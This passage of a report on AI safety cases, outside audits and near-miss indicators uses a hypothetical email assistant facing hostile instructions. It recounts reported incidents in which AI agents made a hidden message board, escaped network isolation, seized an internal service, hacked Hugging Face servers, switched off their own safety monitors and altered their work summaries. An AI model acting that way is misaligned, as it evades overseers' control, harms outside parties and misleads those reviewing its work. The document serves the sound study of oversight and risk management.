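4. Write down the known doubts, and what the team would have to learn before it reopened the decision.

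People often skip the second step. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example in which the claim that an AI system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rested directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. The reader has to guess why a test result should hold outside the test.

For the email assistant, the claim might be that hostile instructions will cause no more than 50 harmful actions a month in the public release, which will handle 50 million tasks a month. The developer has three safeguards. A filter removes suspicious text before the model reads an email, a second model compares each payment with what the user asked for, and the user confirms payments to new recipients. Here is a first draft of the case, with invented figures.

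| Smaller claim | Evidence | Known doubts |
|---|---|---|
| About 5,000 tasks a month contain a hostile instruction | A search of a random sample of consenting users' mail | The search misses unfamiliar attacks, and criminals may send more after the launch |
| Without safeguards, the assistant would obey 20% of them | Trials on copies of real mailboxes | The model may recognise the trials as tests |
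| The three safeguards together miss 0.1% of the resulting harmful actions | Each missed 10% in its own test | Nobody has tested all three together |
| Staff would notice a rise above 50 a month and halt payments | A drill with staged complaints | The drill took place during office hours |

The argument multiplies the first three figures:

5,000 × 20% × 0.1% = 1 harmful action a month.

That is a fiftieth of the limit, so the assistant appears to have plenty of room for error. An engineer who wanted to refuse the launch would start with the third row.

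### Why safeguards must be judged together

If the three safeguards fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all of them is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

But suppose all three safeguards treat established suppliers as safe. The filter lets suppliers' messages through, the second model classifies payments to them as normal, and the confirmation step applies only to new recipients. A criminal who has taken over a supplier's email account can then get past all three.

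Suppose 5% of attacks are of this kind, and the safeguards fail independently on the other 95%. To miss 10% overall, each must miss about 5.3% of those other attacks, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 is about 0.10. The share that gets past all three is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501, or about 5%.

The assistant would therefore take about 50 harmful actions a month instead of 1, which leaves no room for error. Testing each safeguard separately would have given the same results in both cases. If the team knows only that each safeguard misses 10%, the share that every safeguard misses could be anywhere from 0 to 10%, so the team can't claim a rate below the 10% it could have claimed with a single safeguard.

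To find out, the team has to run the same attacks against all three safeguards at once. If 5% of attacks get past all three, a test of 59 attacks has a 95% chance of including at least one success. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the true share is no more than 0.1% would take about 3,000 attacks without a success. Both tests must include attacks from hacked suppliers in a realistic proportion. If criminals discovered the shared weakness after the launch and every attack exploited it, the assistant would take all 1,000 harmful actions a month, as many as it would with no safeguards.

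Adding a fourth safeguard that also treated suppliers as trusted would leave the total at about 50 a month. It would be better to adopt the requirement the team derived from its STPA and ask users to confirm again whenever a recipient's account number changes. If users then caught four out of five fraudulent changes, only about 1% of attacks would get past all the safeguards, and the total would fall to about 10 a month.

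OpenAI's safeguards have also had shared weaknesses. In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, agents that should have been isolated from each other and from the internet used the same internal service to communicate and to get online, according to 日本時事新聞. The two barriers might have looked separate on a diagram, but both depended on that service. After a model got around its network isolation that September, OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers. It can also now cut off a model's output centrally within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if the researcher who wrote the program didn't give it an off switch.

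### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, when it had stopped training its most capable models, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases covering reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities emerge in complex ways, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

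The documentation covers how the company trains the model to behave as intended, contains it and monitors it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives examples of each. Developers should repair training tasks that reward cheating, have strong models attack the sandboxes, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. They should also track whether models recognise tests, and set limits in advance that would block a run if crossed.

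*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for a Chinese financial news site, describes how OpenAI would challenge a safety case. Once the team has finished the case, another employee writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and estimating the risk independently. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case's contents. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security hole.

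Individual vetoes make it harder for one enthusiastic executive to push a run through. But all the reviewers read the same document, so they may all miss whatever it leaves out. The dissent report is the main protection against that. In performance reviews, OpenAI would also hold the leaders in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and any incident response. This gives them a reason to take the work seriously, but it could also discourage them from reporting small incidents.

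IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI had started applying its safety guidelines for frontier AI training. The guidelines include an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time. They don't cover internal use or public release, so the strictest rules about dissent and vetoes apply only to part of a model's development.

### What Anthropic learned from its first attempt

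Anthropic had already tried to write something like a safety case for a finished model. In its pilot sabotage risk report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4, which it had released in May 2025, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe through sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions the model itself initiates, such as tampering with the results of safety experiments or stealing a copy of itself. In a talk titled *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) said the report took about six months and came to about 60 pages. He preferred to call it a "risk report" because, in other industries, "safety case" implies rigorous methods and decades of statistics that AI safety doesn't yet have.

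The team had planned to make its case with three largely independent arguments: that the model wasn't capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it wouldn't attempt it, and that Anthropic would stop it if it did. None of the three was strong enough on its own. Without monitoring, current models can already do quite a lot of harm. Bowman was fairly convinced that the model had no hidden hostile intentions, but the team couldn't rule out rare cases in which something in a conversation pushed it out of its normal character. And neither Anthropic nor its competitors had all the monitoring needed to make the third argument convincing.

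The team instead identified nine pathways to catastrophe, each built around the crucial first action the model would have to take. It gathered a few dozen specific claims about the model and the company's safeguards, then wrote a couple of pages on each pathway explaining why those claims made the risk low. This structure is more modest than three pillars, but the reasoning is easier to check because a reader can find the claims that support the argument about each pathway.

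Most of the time went into finding out who at the company would see it if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how soon anyone would respond. Hundreds of people provided the answers. This matters because a monitor prevents harm only if someone acts on its warnings in time. When OpenAI's model got online in September 2026, for example, the monitoring system detected it within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but the company stopped the task only after two and a half hours.

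The work also uncovered a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking. Two or three of the nine pathways depended on it, and separate assessments tend to miss such shared weaknesses. Bowman said the report made clear which safeguards to improve next, and that practicing on hypothetical models had been much less useful than working with a real one.

Two groups checked the result. A separate team inside Anthropic had the same information and wrote a critique. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has no financial relationship with Anthropic, received an unredacted version and could request information from many parts of the company. Both disagreed with some details but agreed that the risk was very low.

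The report appeared several months after the model's release, so it couldn't have informed the decision to release it. Bowman accepted that the process was too slow and thought later reports would take less time. Anthropic has promised a report for every future model that advances the frontier.

### Four standards for "enough"

Even with a perfect estimate of residual risk, developers and regulators need a standard for deciding whether that risk is acceptable. They use several, and a product can meet one while failing another.

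| Standard | The assessor asks | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed risk threshold | Is the risk below a limit set in advance? | The estimated risk is within the limit | Whether the limit is right, and whether a cheap safeguard could reduce the risk further |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Would every further safeguard cost far more than it is worth? | The developer has taken every reasonable precaution it knows of | Whether anyone should accept the risk that remains |
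| No worse than existing products | Does it do more harm than the product it would replace? | People who switch are no worse off | Whether either product is safe enough |
| Compliance with a stated process | Did the developer follow its own procedure? | The developer kept its word | How large the risk is |

Suppose the email assistant goes ahead with its shared weakness and takes 50 harmful actions a month, just meeting the threshold. At $3,000 each, they cost users $1.8 million a year. An extra safeguard would cost $1.2 million a year and halve those losses, saving $900,000. The Hand formula wouldn't require the safeguard, because the safeguard costs more than it saves, but the standard of reasonable practicability would, because it lets a developer refuse a safeguard only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. That test comes from the English case *Edwards v National Coal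 Board* (1949), which concerned a miner killed when an unsupported roadway collapsed.

If a rival assistant takes 80 harmful actions per 50 million tasks, the new one is also no worse than an existing product. But for someone who used to pay every bill by hand, the right comparison is with paying by hand. If the company's procedure only requires the team to test each safeguard separately, the team has fully complied, even though the team's estimate was fifty times too low.

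A threshold is the clearest of these standards when someone can measure the risk. British safety regulators combine it with reasonable practicability. They treat risks above an upper limit as intolerable whatever the cost of reducing them, and expect companies to keep reducing risks below it until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This approach suits the assistant well, but it is much harder to apply to a catastrophe whose probability nobody can estimate within a factor of ten. For those risks, developers mostly set thresholds for what a model can do rather than for the risk it poses. For example, the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk from a model with High capability, and leaves OpenAI to decide what is sufficient.

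Capability thresholds have measurement problems too. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal by Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for thresholds shared by the whole industry. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before a model crossed each one. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect some improvements, including those from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds. Its main advantage is that a company would no longer fall behind by taking more precautions than its rivals.

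### What developers promise and what the law requires

Most leading developers now publish a framework that explains how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded 12 of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible for them.

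Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have scored much higher using known methods. The difference was largest for governance, where the best practices together earned 75% and the median company earned 20%. Developers can also borrow more from older industries in governance than in any other area.

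Nearly all the frameworks shared some omissions. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks they didn't already know about. None reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. Plans for a model that escapes human control mostly described future research. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audits.

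Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often promised only that they "may consider" serious steps such as a pause. Several measured their risk relative to competitors', so each company could truthfully claim to be no worse than the others while all of them became less careful.

The scores rate the companies' written frameworks, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they graded whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. Some frameworks have changed since the study. Still, it shows that an outsider could have held the companies to little at the end of 2025.

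The law now gives these documents more weight. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice. It must then give the AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. Under the code, the developer should also decide in advance what risk it will accept, go ahead only if the model meets that test, and explain its reasoning in a report on the model. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes how OpenAI has organised its duties around these rules, with reassessments every six months and a yearly review of its framework.

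California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage risks from internal use. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework.

SB 53 therefore mostly requires companies to follow the process they have stated. It helps the public find out whether a company kept its promises, but it doesn't set a limit on risk. It may even reward vagueness, since a company can hardly violate a promise to act "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. The EU code comes closer to requiring a decision about risk, although the developer still proposes the limit.

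### When a safety case is only paperwork

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military patrol plane. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In the *Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the aircraft's safety case, prepared in the few years before the fire, should have revealed the danger. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been in service for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a way to document that.

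Feakins and colleagues fear that AI developers could produce the same kind of "paper safety". They argue that most work on AI safety cases begins when a model is nearly ready for release and is meant to show that tests have found nothing seriously wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices engineers made throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds at it are only part of the argument for its safety. A safety case started when a model is nearly ready is too late to influence the model's design. By then, the company has also spent a lot of money and will probably have announced a release date.

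Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects more broadly that safety cases harm people's reasoning, and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone who has to defend a conclusion will tend to notice what supports it. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk from the beginning, so his criticism applies to how AI researchers have used the method rather than to the method itself.

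They want developers to start the case during design, base it on a systematic search for hazards, and keep updating it until they retire the system. It should record training decisions as well as test results. It should also cover the organisation, because the more capable a system is, the more damage a careless company could do with it. For the email assistant, the team would start the case before building the confirmation step. The team might then notice that all three safeguards depended on trusting suppliers, when changing one of them would still be easy.

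AI developers have to rely more heavily on tests than engine makers do, even if they document every design choice. An engineer can calculate how much stress an engine blade will bear, but nobody can yet deduce from a training method how a large language model will behave. Developers can still ask, before testing a model, whether its proposed design would make it harder to monitor.

People disagree about whether a second document alongside the safety case would help. Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with short "risk cases", so that their writers would look for danger instead of trying to prove that there was none. Other researchers have suggested that AI developers review both. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. This is a weak reason by itself, because the ministry's experience with aircraft doesn't settle what would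 work for AI. OpenAI's dissent report has much the same purpose as a risk case, and it is worth having because its writers also look for danger.

An outsider can look for two signs that a safety case did more than justify a decision. The company should have written the first draft well before it chose a launch date, and it should have changed something because of the safety case. Anthropic's report fails the first test because it came after the release, but it does well on the second because it revealed the neglected problem with file permissions.

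### Bringing in outside reviewers

Outside reviewers can check whether the evidence in a safety case is true. The value of their approval depends on what the company lets them see and publish. The AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research tried such a review at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They published a summary that October, and The Straits Times ran Reuters' account, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

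Each organisation sent one researcher. The researchers had access to OpenAI's internal code and documentation and to some of its technical staff, which the two groups called "a deep level of access". They worked on company devices that never left the building, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site. They found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including its monitoring.

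OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the reviewers had agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the reviewers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. They said they expected more transparency in future. OpenAI said it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the fixes. They had also assessed the monitoring system only as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it.

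The pilot shows that outsiders with good access can find faults that a company has missed, even in three weeks. It doesn't show whether the system was adequate after OpenAI made its changes, and the public has only OpenAI's own statement that it was.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a larger programme, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. According to ITPro, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to test four claims that could appear in a safety case: that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't provoke them to try, that they haven't tried during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning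 behind an attempt.

Apollo's terms improve on the pilot's in one important respect. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and that Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so.

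Critics still doubt how independent the assessors will be. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can often approve the members of the research teams and choose which staff the teams speak to. The magazine and thezvi both argue that these terms fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the kind of access that employees have. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

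Some restrictions on outside assessors are reasonable, since an assessor could pass trade secrets to a rival. It is harder to justify letting the developer choose the interviewees, because it can then keep assessors away from the people most likely to know about a problem. A developer that wants outsiders to trust the result should let the assessors choose whom to interview, allow them to disclose where it has removed information, and invite them back to test the fixes.

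## Near misses and other early signs

Once people start using a system, its developer can learn from what happens to them, but serious harm is usually too rare to show whether the risk is changing. Near misses, failed safeguards and odd behaviour are more frequent, so the developer can use them to detect a change sooner.

Suppose one of the email assistant's hazards causes a serious loss about once in ten years and a near miss about ten times a year, and a model update doubles both rates. The chance of a year without a serious loss falls only from 90% to 82%, so the team will probably see nothing wrong. But near misses would rise to about 20 a year. If the rates hadn't changed, a year with 20 or more near misses would occur only about 0.3% of the time, so the team would have good reason to investigate. Near misses give this warning only if they have the same causes as the losses.

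### Leading and lagging indicators

A lagging indicator measures harm that has already occurred, such as the number of users who lost money. A leading indicator should change before the harm does. An AI developer could start with four:

| Leading indicator | What it can reveal early | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Share of known hazards with a working test | Gaps in testing | Hazards that nobody has listed, and tests that don't resemble real use |
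| Age of unresolved findings | Known weaknesses that nobody is fixing | Findings that someone closed without a fix or never wrote down |
| Time from a warning to human review | Alarms that nobody answers | Events that trigger no warning, and reviews that reach the wrong conclusion |
| Share of activity under monitoring | How much could go wrong unseen | Whether the unmonitored part is the most dangerous |

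A team should report the age of its oldest serious finding as well as the median age, because the median can hide the worst case. If nine findings are 5 days old and the tenth is 300 days old, the median age is 5 days.

The share of activity under monitoring can also mislead, because a high overall percentage can hide a serious gap. Before July 2026, OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning of models in many of its largest training runs and in most internal coding work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that those monitors didn't cover the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the breach. In those evaluations, capable models practised hacking with some safeguards turned off.

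The percentage is also wrong if the developer doesn't know about all the activity. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. A count based on the monitoring system's records would miss that activity. The developer should count activity from a separate source, such as records of who used which computers.

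### The Hugging Face incident

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 followed about seven weeks of early signs. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the fullest account.

In May, some agents in training couldn't finish their tasks because they lacked a file or internet access. On 12 May one of them left a note on an internal service that supplied software packages, asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, until the service had become a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. By 26 May agents had also used the service to reach the internet without permission. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.

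On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the internal network. On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation that tests whether models can find and exploit security flaws. They saw that agents were using the service as a message board and as a way to move through the network, but advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

The agents used the service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt the service. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet and started a new message board.

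Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents looking for solutions to their evaluation tasks broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not link the attack to its own agents until 20 July, after another security alert.

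OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) says that around 1,200 agents had used the message board and around 700 had joined the attack. It lists three missed chances to spot the activity: the May observation, the June alert and the July outage. But there were only three investigators, and they had only six days. OpenAI let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, so the account of what staff noticed in May comes from OpenAI alone.

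### What each sign should have meant at the time

To allow for hindsight, it is fairest to ask what a reasonable team would have concluded from what it knew on the day.

In late May, the messages between agents could have seemed odd but unimportant, since OpenAI trains some models to work together. But the agents' forbidden internet access showed that their isolation had failed, and a team could see that it was unreliable without foreseeing an attack on another company. A reasonable team would have found out how the agents got online and warned everyone who relied on the same isolation, especially those running hacking evaluations.

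On 27 June, the on-call staff had an innocent explanation for the alert, because an evaluation of hacking naturally produces activity that looks like hacking. But finding the source of an alert doesn't show that the activity stayed within its limits. The package service wasn't a target in the evaluation, and agents were using it to move through OpenAI's network. The team should have paused the run until it knew how far the agents had got. A pause would have delayed one evaluation by perhaps a few days, which would have been worth it even if the alert had turned out to be harmless.

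OpenAI's decision on 5 July to resume the evaluations after the outage is the hardest to defend. By then it knew that its agents had taken control of a service they were only supposed to download software from. Repairing the known weaknesses made sense, but models that had found one unknown flaw could probably find another. A reasonable team would have kept the evaluations off until there was a second, independent barrier between the agents and the internet.

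According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for the response in July didn't know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. Yet one team had seen it in May and another in June. A shared record of near misses, with one person responsible for reading it, might have brought the three signs together.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In its shorter account, published the same day, it accepted slightly more blame, writing that they "should have" done so.

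OpenAI now requires responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If the June alert had been classified as that severe, the staff would have had to pause the run, because they had confirmed the activity was real. The rule will cause some unnecessary pauses, and it depends on someone classifying the alert correctly. OpenAI has said its newer monitoring would have caught the July activity more than a day before the breach.

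### Why people find near misses reassuring

People often treat a near miss as evidence that a system works. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, people, including NASA staff and students, judged a manager who had skipped checks on an unmanned spacecraft. Each read one of three accounts in which the manager made the same decisions. In the first, the mission went well. In the second, a design flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because of the chance position of the sun. In the third, the same flaw destroyed the mission. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and lower after the failure.

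In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely dust storm. They all knew that a severe storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. Half also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen later reported in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2011) that about three quarters of the people who knew this chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

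A past success can be evidence of safety, so some change of mind is reasonable, but the evidence here is weak. If the 40% figure were right, a rover would still survive three storms in a row about 22% of the time. Participants were also making imaginary decisions, without engineers to consult or a career at stake, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a real workplace.

OpenAI hasn't explained its staff's thinking in enough detail to show whether they made this mistake. But by early July they had seen agents break out of their limits several times with no known harm to anyone else, and people are likely to make the mistake in those circumstances.

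A team can counter this by recording what would have happened without the luck. When a fraudster mistypes an account number and the bank returns the assistant's payment, the team should record the full amount as a potential loss and note that no safeguard stopped it. If the user instead spots the fraud on the confirmation screen, the team should credit that safeguard, because it would probably prevent a similar loss again.

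### Texas City and the accident triangle

A team can also measure the wrong kind of small event. On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower while restarting a unit. Flammable liquid poured out of a vent stack and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The refinery had a low rate of personal injuries, and managers had taken this as a sign of safety. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated the explosion and concluded in 2007 that the injury rate had not accurately reflected the danger.

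Injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strains. A company can reduce these with better boots and handrails, which are worth having but don't stop a tower from overflowing. Preventing an overflow depended on working instruments, maintenance and safe start-up procedures, all of which BP had let deteriorate under pressure to cut costs. The escapes of flammable vapour from the same system were more relevant signs. They had happened several times in the previous decade, usually without a fire.

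Injury rates were appealing partly because of a much older idea. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, estimated that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 similar ones cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety trainers often draw this as a triangle, with major accidents at the top. Many companies concluded that if they reduced the small accidents, the major ones would fall in proportion.

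Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele point out that Heinrich's original records no longer exist, so nobody can check the figures. They also argue that serious accidents often have different causes from minor ones. Defenders reply that Heinrich was comparing accidents of the same kind, and that near misses and injuries from one hazard do share causes. The defenders' argument is reasonable for a single hazard, but even then the ratio has to be measured and can change. There is no reason to expect a fixed ratio across different hazards.

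Suppose that each month the assistant pays 5,000 small bills twice and sends 50 house deposits to strangers. If engineers stopped the double payments, the number of failures would fall by 99%. But expected losses would fall only from $350,000 to $250,000 a month, and just as many people would lose their deposits.

OpenAI found a real example when it reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face breach. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, had risen sharply. The overall rate alone would not have revealed this change, so a team should count near misses separately for each hazard and level of severity.

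### How to read a count of reports

Suppose the assistant's staff and users report 40 near misses in one quarter and 80 in the next. The number of events may have risen, or people may have become more willing to report them. To tell, the team needs to know the share of events that people report:

number of events = number of reports / share reported.

Reports doubled from 40 in the first quarter to 80 in the second. If people reported 20% of events in the first quarter and 50% in the second, the number of events fell by a fifth, from 40 / 0.2 = 200 to 80 / 0.5 = 160.

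The team can estimate the share by staging some events and counting how many reach it. If 10 of 20 staged complaints arrive, the best estimate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 73%. The 80 reports could then represent 110 to 294 events, so the team couldn't tell whether the number of events had fallen. If 100 of 200 staged complaints arrive, the range narrows to about 140 to 187. Even this assumes that staff pass on real complaints as often as staged ones, and that the earlier 20% was accurate.

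The number of events also depends on how much the assistant is used. If it handled twice as many tasks in the second quarter, 160 events would mean the rate per task had fallen by 60%.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

Until September 2026, OpenAI had no regular system for telling the public when its models misbehaved. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company called its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Some disclosures came only after outsiders had found the problem. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* carries a Reuters report that OpenAI staff knew the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki that spring but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

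On 16 September the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports. Any employee can now flag a case of misalignment, which means model behaviour that departs from what its developers and users intend. Safety and alignment staff then decide whether to disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

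| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex, and may involve outside parties or a broader safety review | None |

The short deadlines could make small signs public while they are still useful. If OpenAI had applied the 12-day target to what its staff saw on about 26 May, it would have published a report around 11 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Other developers could have checked their own systems for similar message boards, and outsiders might have asked harder questions about the company's isolation.

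However, the most serious cases have no deadline. OpenAI told reporters that the Hugging Face incident would have gone on the slowest track. Going slowly makes sense because publishing an unrepaired security flaw could help attackers. But the company could set a deadline for a short first notice and publish the details later.

The reports can't show how common misalignment is. OpenAI warns that they describe individual cases and don't cover everything it knows about. In one report, the company found 27 instances of an unreleased model altering the summaries it used to continue its work, but readers can't calculate a rate without knowing how many summaries OpenAI checked. A developer could make such reports much more informative by publishing how many records it searched and what share of known cases its search detects.

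The framework also leaves OpenAI to decide which of its own failures to disclose. The Indian Express reports that the company plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

### Public databases and lessons from aviation

Public databases that depend on journalism, such as the AI Incident Database, can miss almost every event of a given kind. Suppose half the assistant's victims notice a wrongful payment, a tenth of those complain in public, and journalists cover one complaint in a hundred. Only one wrongful payment in 2,000 would reach a database. If the assistant made 100 a month, that would be one entry every 20 months on average. Entries could also rise because journalists had become more interested in AI.

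Incident databases help people learn how systems fail, but they are a poor way to measure how often failures happen. They also depend on outsiders being able to see the failure, which is rarely possible when a model misbehaves inside a developer's own network.

Aviation now has a way to collect reports from insiders. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after making a similar mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the industry had no system at the time for passing the warning to other airlines.

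Since 1976, pilots, controllers and others have sent confidential reports to NASA through the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA warns that because the reports are voluntary, they can't be used to measure how often a problem occurs.

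*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws on systems in transport and other fields, and recommends combining mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports and reports from the public. The most useful features for AI developers to copy would be a recipient other than the reporter's employer and protection for people who report their own mistakes. A confidential system would have allowed the OpenAI team that noticed the message board in May to alert other companies without waiting for OpenAI to publish.

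Copying aviation would be harder in other ways. Airlines fly similar aircraft under common rules, so what one crew learns often applies directly to others. AI developers keep their systems secret from one another, and a detailed report could reveal a trade secret or a method of attack. A pilot can usually explain what went wrong, but finding out why a model misbehaved may take a long investigation.

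METR wants independent researchers to carry out such investigations. According to The Decoder, METR says these researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. That is far more access than the investigators of the Hugging Face incident had. METR also suggests narrower initial inquiries that could establish the basic facts quickly.

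### Targets that reward silence

Managers who are rewarded for low incident counts can either prevent incidents or discourage people from reporting them, and discouraging reports is usually easier. In the example above, a manager whose team reported 80 near misses instead of 40 would lose a bonus even though both reporting and safety improved that quarter.

Fear of lawsuits can also stop employees from reporting near misses, just as it can stop a team from writing down its hazards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the breach and that other states asked it to preserve internal documents. The states need such evidence to do their jobs, but seeking it can add to that fear. Protecting people who report promptly and punishing those who conceal what they know would make staying silent riskier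 than reporting.

Leading indicators can mislead too. Suppose the team has a working test for 60 of the assistant's 80 known hazards, or 75%. If the team searches hard and finds 20 more hazards, the figure drops to 60%, although the team now knows more. If it instead deletes the 20 untested hazards from its list, the figure rises to 100% without making anyone safer. Staff can also shorten the time to review by dismissing each warning as soon as they open it, or reduce the age of findings by marking old ones as accepted risks.

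Managers should therefore see the numbers behind each percentage and the reasons for anything the team removed. Someone outside the team should also reopen a random sample of closed findings and dismissed warnings each month. If the sample includes an alert like the one on 27 June, the reviewer can ask what the on-call staff knew about how far the agents had got, and restart the investigation if they knew little.

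## Estimating how much harm was prevented

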